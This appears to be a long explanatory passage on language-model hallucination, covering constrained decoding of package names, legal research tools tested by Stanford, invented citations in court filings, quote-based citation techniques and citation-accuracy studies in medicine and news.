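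Offering "none of the above" makes the right answer possible but doesn't ensure that a model will choose it. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model chose this option too rarely, even after seeing examples. A developer therefore still has to test how often a model uses it, just as they would when allowing a model to abstain on open questions.

When a prompt mentions a nonexistent package, the correct reply is that the package doesn't exist, so having the option to say this matters more. When Djire and colleagues put fabricated names into their prompts, the share of invented packages rose by as much as 45 percentage points. With the system that Liu and colleagues built, a model can still say in ordinary text that a package doesn't exist, but once it has written "pip install" it has to name a real package that the user didn't ask for.

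Required form fields can force a model to invent an answer in the same way. Companies often have a model fill in a form so that another program can process the result. If the form requires a delivery date and the invoice doesn't give one, constrained decoding blocks "not stated" and allows only a date. The model then has to make one up, even if it would otherwise have reported the gap. The invented date also passes every format check, so the receiving program can't detect the error from the format. Allowing the field to be empty or to contain "not stated" lets the model report that the date is missing.

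### How blocking can reverse a preference

The figures of 0.67 and 0.33 assume that the software compares whole names. When it works token by token, it can end up favouring B. Suppose B begins with the same token as the nonexistent package that has a probability of 0.50, while A begins with a different one. The shared token then has a probability of 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, and A's first token has 0.30. The software blocks the other 0.05 and rescales:

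shared token: 0.65 / 0.95 ≈ 0.68

A's first token: 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32

After the shared token, B is the only listed name left, so it gets the whole 0.68. The model originally gave A twice the probability of B, but with the block it recommends B about twice as often as A.

This happens because the software checks only whether a listed name can still follow, not how probable that name is. In a more extreme example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five binary digits, with all 32 combinations equally likely. A string starting with 0 may contain only zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Each should have a probability of 1/17. But the model still starts with 0 half of the time, and the software then forces four more zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

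To avoid the distortion, the software would have to know at each step the total probability of all valid continuations. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this is generally impractical to compute. It is feasible for a short list, because a program can have the model score each complete name and then rescale the scores once, which would give the original 0.67 and 0.33. Doing this for every name on PyPI would take far too long.

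With package names, the distortion can help or hurt. Liu and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to install a tool called Protocol Buffers, suggests the nonexistent "google-protobuf". If the model has already written "google-", the block can only lead it to another package whose name starts that way, and it can no longer produce the correct name, "protobuf". But 54 of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented are one character away from a real package. If the user needs that package, the block may correct the spelling.

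### Looking the name up afterwards

A program can also let the model write freely and check each name against the registry afterwards. This doesn't distort the model's choice, and it works with any model. Constrained decoding needs the model's probabilities at every step, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that services such as OpenAI's didn't provide them. Some providers have since built constraints into their services, but customers can use only the kinds they offer.

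More importantly, a lookup shows when the model has failed. If a name isn't in the registry, the program can query the model again, try another model or warn the user. With a block, the program can't distinguish a package the model learned well in training from one it chose only because nothing else was allowed.

However, asking again often doesn't help. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a lookup combined with a classifier that flags suspicious packages. They used 300 prompts, about a third of which were designed to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B produced code without a flagged package on 186 of them at the first attempt. A second attempt fixed 28 of the other 114, and a larger Llama model fixed 14 more. The remaining 72 prompts, nearly a quarter, ended with a warning.

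Raj and Sahu also report that about half of the 179 names their system flagged were already on PyPI, and conclude that a lookup alone would have caught only the other half. This probably overstates how much a lookup would miss. Their program collected names from import statements, and 36 of the roughly 90 flags for existing names were for "pil", the name correct code uses to import Pillow. Many of these roughly 90 flags may therefore have been false alarms.

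Still, a package can be in a registry without being safe or being the one the model's code needs. This problem affects a block as much as a lookup, since both depend on the same list. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list of trusted packages more effective than the full registry, but note that it needs constant checking and updating. A shorter list also leaves out more of the packages that users legitimately need, so "none of these" is the right answer more often.

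### What strict formats do to reasoning

Constraining a whole answer can do more damage than constraining a single name. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with structured formats such as JSON on reasoning and classification tasks, and found that stricter formats generally worsened reasoning.

Some of the largest losses came from format instructions alone, without any blocking. On school maths problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% in free text and 23% when the prompt prescribed the JSON fields. Software couldn't read about 60% of its JSON answers, which may explain most of the drop. Proper constrained decoding would have prevented those errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% to 49% with almost no unreadable answers, so its loss needs another explanation.

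One likely cause is the order of the fields. In JSON mode, which forces valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning on a task of joining the last letters of several words. It therefore committed to an answer before working through the problem, like the models in the snowballing experiment that began with "Yes" or "No".

Tam and colleagues also found evidence against a general ban on strict formats. They tested GPT-4o mini with a newer option that enforces the exact fields of a form as well as valid JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

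| Task | Free text | JSON mode | Exact fields enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

The stricter option did better than JSON mode on all three tasks and better than free text on one. It differed from free text by about 1 to 3 points, which is small compared with how much free-text scores varied with the prompt's wording. So strictness alone can't explain the losses, and how a provider implements the format matters a good deal.

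On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text, and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash was markedly better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that having fewer possible answers reduces mistakes, though they didn't test this separately. Choosing a package from a list is more like choosing a diagnosis than solving a maths problem.

The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the losses may differ for newer ones. The simplest precaution is still sensible, which is to let the model reason first and constrain only the final choice. Tam and colleagues also had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format, and most models performed nearly as well as they did with free text alone.

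### Which tasks fit on a list

A closed list is useful when someone can write down all the acceptable answers in advance and the likely error is an answer that isn't on the list. Package names meet both conditions, as do database columns, the departments a company forwards complaints to, and the identifiers of passages in a set of documents.

Birthdays meet only the first condition. A developer could easily list every date in the year, but that list would include all three false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Tauman Kalai.

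Biographies, summaries and explanations can't be chosen from a closed list, because there are too many acceptable ways to write them. But part of a longer answer often can be. When a model writes a program, for example, software can restrict the package names to a list and leave the rest of the code unrestricted. The model may then choose a suitable package but still call a function that the package doesn't have.

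## Searching before answering: the case of legal research tools

Software can look up text relevant to a legal question and give it to the model before the model answers, even though nobody can list every correct answer in advance. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Legal publishers have promoted RAG heavily to lawyers, some of whom had already filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

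### From question to answer in four steps

The question "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" contains an outdated assumption. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The correct answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution, and that courts now use rational basis review, a much more lenient test.

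A retrieval system first turns the question into a query. A keyword search uses words such as "undue burden" and "abortion". Many systems instead convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Either way, the user's assumption carries over into the query, so the system searches for text about the old standard rather than whatever replaced it.

The software then ranks the passages in its collection. BM25, a common keyword method, gives a passage a higher score if it contains the query's words often, especially the rare ones. A system that uses embeddings has already computed one for each passage, and it measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

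similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's, and a score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Neither method measures whether a passage is still good law. A 2005 opinion that applies the undue burden standard at length could easily rank above a short note that the Supreme Court has abolished that standard.

Next, the software puts the highest-ranked passages into the prompt along with the question. If it takes ten passages, the eleventh never reaches the model. Systems also usually split long documents into pieces, and the piece that explains the standard may not include the sentence saying that the standard no longer applies.

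Finally, the model writes the answer. It may misread a passage, or ignore it and answer from memory. Its training text probably includes a lot of writing from the thirty years when *Casey* was the law.

Two commercial tools got this question wrong. Lexis+ AI presented the undue burden standard as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that case's description of *Casey*. Ask Practical Law AI also answered that the standard applies, and cited three articles. All three discussed the overturning of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so the answer contradicted the correct information that the search had found.

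### How Stanford tested the tools

Both wrong answers appear in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), which reports the first systematic test of such products, done to check the vendors' claims. The Lexis+ AI answer came from an earlier trial that didn't count towards the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Neither company had published supporting evidence.

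Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. The researchers compared all three with GPT-4 Turbo, which had no search tool.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, filing the list before the test so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. They had already tried one, the undue burden question. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

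The researchers scored every response by hand for correctness, then checked whether the correct ones were grounded. For example, a response stating that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. A response counted as accurate if it was correct and grounded, hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was ungrounded or a refusal.

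This definition of "grounded" is stricter than usual because the source must also be the law that applies. Under the usual definition, an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated passage is grounded. A fourth scorer rescored 48 responses without seeing the original scores and agreed with those scores 85% of the time.

The table shows percentages of all responses. The last column is calculated from the others by leaving out incomplete responses.

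| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so much of their advantage came from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate but gave less than a third as many accurate answers.

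The comparison probably also overstates the benefit of retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and "not hedge unless absolutely necessary", to make its responses comparable with those of the legal tools. This instruction discourages abstention and may have raised GPT-4's hallucination rate. The legal tools also differ from GPT-4 in ways other than search, so the test can't isolate the effect of retrieval.

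Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw's more chances to include an error. If errors were independent and equally common per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate in the last column from 21% to

1 − 0.79^(350/219) ≈ 31%

Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length explains less than half of the gap.

### How the companies replied

The first version of the study, in May 2024, didn't include the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the "nearly zero" remark had been about that tool. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access. The company then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the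 other two.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included types that its customers rarely or never ask. That is a fair point about the overall rate, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't claim to estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But hallucinations were also common on the general research questions, which are what such tools are for. Even 90% accuracy falls short of "nearly zero" hallucinations, and outsiders can't check the figure without the company's questions and grades.

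LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company explained that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. This promise covers only whether the linked document is real, not whether the answer is right. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would keep this promise even if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

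In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

### What newer evaluations found

The journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports the same main results, so its figures still describe the products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the models behind such products have changed substantially since.

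*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluated eight systems built for research. Each paired a retrieval method, either BM25 or E5 embeddings, with one of four language models. The benchmark had 317 questions, in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and in French on Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert wrote another 142 questions as a check. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim for the six systems tested on both sets of questions.

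| Search and model | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

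Most of the affected answers contained only one unsupported claim. Retrieval hadn't solved the problem, but these rates aren't comparable with Stanford's because the questions and the definition of hallucination differ.

The rate on the civil code for BM25 with GPT-5, the system Das and colleagues consider most reliable, rose from 8.3% on the benchmark to 33.8% on the expert's questions, the same as one of the Llama systems. Their conclusion that the expert's questions confirm the main trends is therefore too generous to this system. With GPT-5, BM25 did better than E5 on the benchmark but worse on the expert's questions. A developer would need to test search and model together, on questions like those users will ask.

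GPT-5 seems to do better than GPT-4 on a stricter measure that counts only claims the evidence contradicts, but these figures are hard to interpret. The strict rate is sometimes higher than the rate for all unsupported claims, which shouldn't be possible if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones. For example, E5 with GPT-4 has a strict rate of 18.3% and an ordinary rate of 4.2% on the expert's GDPR questions.

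The two studies also had different results on questions with false premises. The tools in the Stanford study were most accurate on these questions, whereas all six systems in the table did worst on them among the expert's GDPR questions. One such question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal as correct on false-premise questions alone, if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

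### Missing, misread and outdated sources

The legal tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with each hallucinated response and judge what went wrong. The table converts their results into errors per 100 questions. One response can appear in several rows.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 8 | 7 | 6 |
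| Source did not apply | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 1 | 0 | under 1 |

The Westlaw tool's searches failed about as often as Lexis+ AI's, but the Westlaw tool made about four times as many reasoning errors. These errors could account for nearly all of the difference between the two tools' hallucination rates. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

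Finding the right source sometimes requires legal reasoning before the search begins. One bar exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognised that the issue was negligence and searched for that, even if the question didn't use the word.

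When the search fails, the model still receives passages, which may look relevant. Magesh and colleagues cite research in which such distracting passages made models' answers worse. The model should abstain if the passages don't contain the answer, but Hintsanen's small test showed that it may do so reliably only when instructed to in the system prompt.

A source can also be on topic but have no legal force. Lexis+ AI described the rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overruled it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) considers this kind of error typical of legal AI since retrieval was introduced. Earlier systems invented citations, while newer ones tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should check whether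 a source exists and also whether it has authority in the relevant jurisdiction on the relevant date.

Reasoning errors occurred even when the prompt contained the right passage. In one case about the online game *Second Life*, the court described the game company's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool attributed this position to the court. On several other cases, its answers were the opposite of what the court had decided.

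### When memory overrides the source

Magesh and colleagues suggest another possible cause: a model may rely more on its training than on the passages in its prompt. This is most likely when a special rule applies but the training text mostly describes the general one. It would also explain why Ask Practical Law AI answered that the undue burden standard still applied, even though its own sources contradicted this. But the model may instead have misread those sources, and an outsider can't tell which happened because the tools don't show exactly which parts of a document the model received.

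Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to remove this conflict by giving the model very few facts to remember. Before pretraining, they replaced the names of people, places, organisations, laws and other entities with placeholders. A sentence about Einstein's birthday would become something like "PERSON12 was born on 14 March 1879". Each name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a different one in other documents. The model can therefore learn how sentences about birthdays work without learning anyone's birthday.

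When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved passages in the same way, then restores them in the answer. Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of small models of up to 3 billion parameters that differed only in whether the training text contained names. They then fine-tuned both models in each pair on every test.

The method suppressed memory. Without any source, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 27.3% of one set of simple factual questions, and its knowledgeless counterpart correctly answered 2.1%. The next table shows how both models did with passages that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia.

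| Test | Score, ordinary | Score, knowledgeless | Abstained, ordinary | Abstained, knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The knowledgeless model scored higher on all three tests despite abstaining more often. The paper emphasises the gains of 20–25% on the first two, but the gain on FEVER was about 6%.

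It also had a larger lead when the search missed the passage with the answer, scoring 62.7 to the ordinary model's 54.3. When the search found that passage, the scores were 89.4 and 86.1. A score of 62.7 is surprisingly high for a model that remembers almost nothing, so other passages must have helped or some answers must have been easy to guess.

In a further test, the models could choose whether to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time and the ordinary one 41%. Unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. This is good evidence that memorized knowledge can interfere with a model's use of sources, at least in small models.

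The main drawback is that the model is nearly useless without a source. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may do better when retrieval fails completely or when a task relies on stable, well-known facts. Developers also can't easily convert an existing model. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its accuracy without sources fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, whereas a model trained from scratch on such text scored 2.9%. The study trained on at most 20 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions, so the effect may differ at that scale.

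Cohen and colleagues didn't test legal questions, and replacing every name could make some of them harder. Westlaw's tool once wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. If both courts appear to a model only as numbered organisations, it can't detect the mistake unless a passage explains which court ranks higher. A legal model needs to lose the outdated information that *Casey* is good law but keep information about how courts work, and replacing every name doesn't separate the two.

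### What a reader can and can't check

Retrieval gives the reader a list of documents to open. Someone who read the three articles behind Ask Practical Law AI's answer would have discovered that the undue burden standard no longer applied. But reading the sources takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use such a tool. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the law firm Paul Weiss tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing firm measures of its benefit, because checking the output was so much work.

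A tool's design can also hide evidence of its errors. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, the error stayed in the answer, but users never saw the citation that could have helped them catch it.

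The list of documents can't show what the search missed. A lawyer who opened *Reynolds* to check Lexis+ AI's answer would have found a real case that described the undue burden standard much as the answer did. LexisNexis's own citation checker displayed a positive symbol next to it. The symbol was accurate, because no court had overturned *Reynolds*, but the answer depended on *Casey*. To find the error, the lawyer would have needed to know already that *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey*, or to run a separate search for later decisions. Even if that search had found none, she couldn't have been sure that none existed.

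## Quotations and citations a reader can check

Checking a citation, such as Lexis+ AI's citation of *Reynolds*, involves several questions, which get harder in roughly this order:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program can look it up in an index |
| Does the quotation occur in it? | A program can search the text |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Someone has to read both and judge; a model can help |
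| Is the source itself right? | Someone has to know the subject or consult other sources |

*Reynolds* fails only on the last question, because the standard it describes no longer applies. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions. It points out that citations, as usually displayed, often establish only that a source exists, and sometimes don't establish even that.

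### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. According to Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

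A copy of an opinion from the same model that cited it is not evidence that the case exists, so readers need to check an independent index. Even an index can be temporarily wrong. Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both imported the opinion's full text, with links to other invented cases, and took several days to remove it.

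A lookup also has to check that the case name matches its reference, which gives a volume, a series and a page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348. That page exists, but the case on it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that looked up only the reference would accept the citation.

Damien Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which nobody confirmed that a model was involved. It can't include invented citations that nobody noticed. The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher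 tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about 250 more than the database contained in mid-December 2025. Most of those 250 must have been added late, and the recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. A separate Canadian count, in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), rose from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

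It also isn't clear that newer models invent fewer cases. Liu and colleagues used the same 92 prompts to generate legal documents with eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.2% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a filing with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers have more to check.

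Some lawyers have relied on a model to check their citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in the brief didn't exist. After further false citations in later filings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. A federal judge in Mississippi also issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and invented passages of legislation. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how a US appeals court took a case away from the judge in October 2026.

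### Misquoted and misdescribed cases

Many of the errors that courts find involve real cases. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones, and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to detect, so misdescriptions probably make up a larger share of all errors than of those that courts notice. If better tools remove the invented cases, the remaining errors will on average be harder to find.

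Liu and colleagues tested how well models detect each kind of error. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to have used a chatbot, and inserted an error into half of them. They added 300 model-written summaries of court rulings. The models being tested could search legal databases.

GPT-5 did best, finding 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, was only 55.0%. If the two figures describe the same results, about 41% of its flags were right:

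precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

Some of the other flags may have been right, because real briefs also contain mistakes. Outside this test, the system found several citation errors in briefs filed with state supreme courts before LLMs came into use. Even so, a court clerk using such a tool would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

GPT-5 reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 83.2% of misdescribed rulings but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to get without a commercial subscription. It also caught 95.2% of false quotations, in which the researchers had replaced one or two words with synonyms. An ordinary text search with the text of the case would catch all of these at almost no cost. It would need to allow for line breaks, omitted words and square brackets, which are legitimate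 differences between a quotation and its source.

### Extracting quotes before writing

Quotations are easy to check by program, so a developer can reduce the reader's work by making the model supply them. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, describes two techniques based on this idea, and a developer can combine them into one procedure:

1. Claude copies out, word for word, the quotes from a document that are most relevant to the task. If there are none, it writes "No relevant quotes found."
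2. It carries out the task using only those quotes, and refers to them by number.
3. It looks for a quote that supports each claim in its draft. If it can't find one, it removes the claim and leaves empty square brackets in its place.

Suppose a company's privacy policy contains the sentence "We delete account data within 30 days of a request." Claude extracts that sentence, then writes that the company deletes all customer data within 30 days. A text search will find the quote in the policy, but the quote covers only account data, and only after a request. Claude should narrow the claim or remove it at the last step.

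In the last step, the model reviews its own answer against evidence in the prompt. It has to compare two pieces of text instead of judging from memory whether it knows a fact, and a person can repeat the comparison. This is more useful than "Do not hallucinate" because both the model and a reader can identify a claim with no supporting quote.

The procedure has two weak points. First, a model can change words while copying a quote. Anthropic's sample prompts leave the copying to the model, so a developer should add a program that searches the document for every quote. Second, the model can leave out a relevant passage. If the policy's next sentence says that backups are kept for a year and Claude doesn't extract it, the analysis can be faithful to every quote and still mislead the reader, and checking the listed quotes won't reveal the omission. The guide gives no figures for how much either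 technique reduces errors or how many sound claims the last step removes.

### Pointers that software guarantees

Anthropic's Citations feature solves the copying problem by having software supply the quoted text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first splits each supplied document into sentences. As Claude writes its answer, it uses a standard format to mark the sentences it cites. The software converts each mark into a position in the document, such as a page number or a range of characters, and extracts the text there.

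The documentation says that citations are therefore "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The model can't cite a passage that doesn't exist, but it can still cite the wrong one, just as a model limited to a closed list of package names can still choose the wrong package.

In the documentation's example, the claim "the grass is green" comes with a pointer to the sentence "The grass is green." If Claude had written that the grass is green all year, the pointer would have been just as valid. For the privacy policy, the software would guarantee that the sentence about account data appears exactly as shown, but not that it supports a claim about all customer data. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, Claude was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant quotes with the feature than with prompts alone. The documentation doesn't give the numbers or guarantee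 that a quote supports the claim it is attached to.

When a model is prompted to give quotes, a reader has to check each quote's wording and whether it supports the claim. The Citations feature removes the need to check the wording, but the reader still has to check whether the quote supports the claim and whether the supplied document is right.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers use two measures of how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to.

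Suppose an assistant answers a question about a museum with four claims and five citations:

| Claim | Citations | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | A, D | Both give 1931 |
| It closes on Mondays | A, B | B gives the closing day, A doesn't mention it |
| Admission is free | C | C gives a price of €5 |
| It has a café | None | |

The citations fully support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations contribute support (A and D for the year, B for the closing day), so precision is 60%. The missing citation for the café lowers only recall, while the unnecessary citation to A for the closing day lowers only precision.

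Removing unsupported claims, as Anthropic's procedure does, raises both scores. Without the claims about admission and the café, recall is 100% (2/2) and precision is 75% (3/4). But the answer is also shorter, and the museum may well have a café. Like the false-answer rate, these measures need to be read alongside how much the model left out.

An answer can also score highly when its most important claim has no citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The response had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeated the question, and none for "three months", which answered it. Averaging over all the citations gives each of these five as much weight as a citation for the answer itself.

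Neither measure tests whether the sources are right. If A and D both had the wrong opening year, the scores would be the same.

### Medical answers and their sources

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits a model's answers into statements and uses a language model to judge whether the cited sources support each one. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that these judgements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

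The preprint also tested whether the links worked. Models without web access had to write web addresses from memory, much like naming a paper's authors, and produced valid ones only 40% to 70% of the time. Searching the web largely removes that problem because the addresses come from the search results, but the cited page may still not support the statement.

The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the sources didn't fully support, and sometimes contradicted. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

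These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some responses. If they were spread at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported. A reader who checks one well-supported answer therefore learns less about the next one than the average suggests.

An unsupported statement may still be true. A model may correctly recall a standard dose but link to a page that doesn't mention it. The study measures how much of the advice a patient or doctor could confirm from the sources, not how much of it was wrong. The models are now old, and the rates may have improved. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a newer approach in which the answering system compares each fact in an answer with retrieved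 passages.

### News assistants and their sources

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They asked the questions in 14 languages and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, and the separation of fact from opinion.

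At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited source didn't support, missing sources, and sources that nobody could verify. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%. The table gives the percentage of each assistant's responses with a significant problem.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing |
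|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
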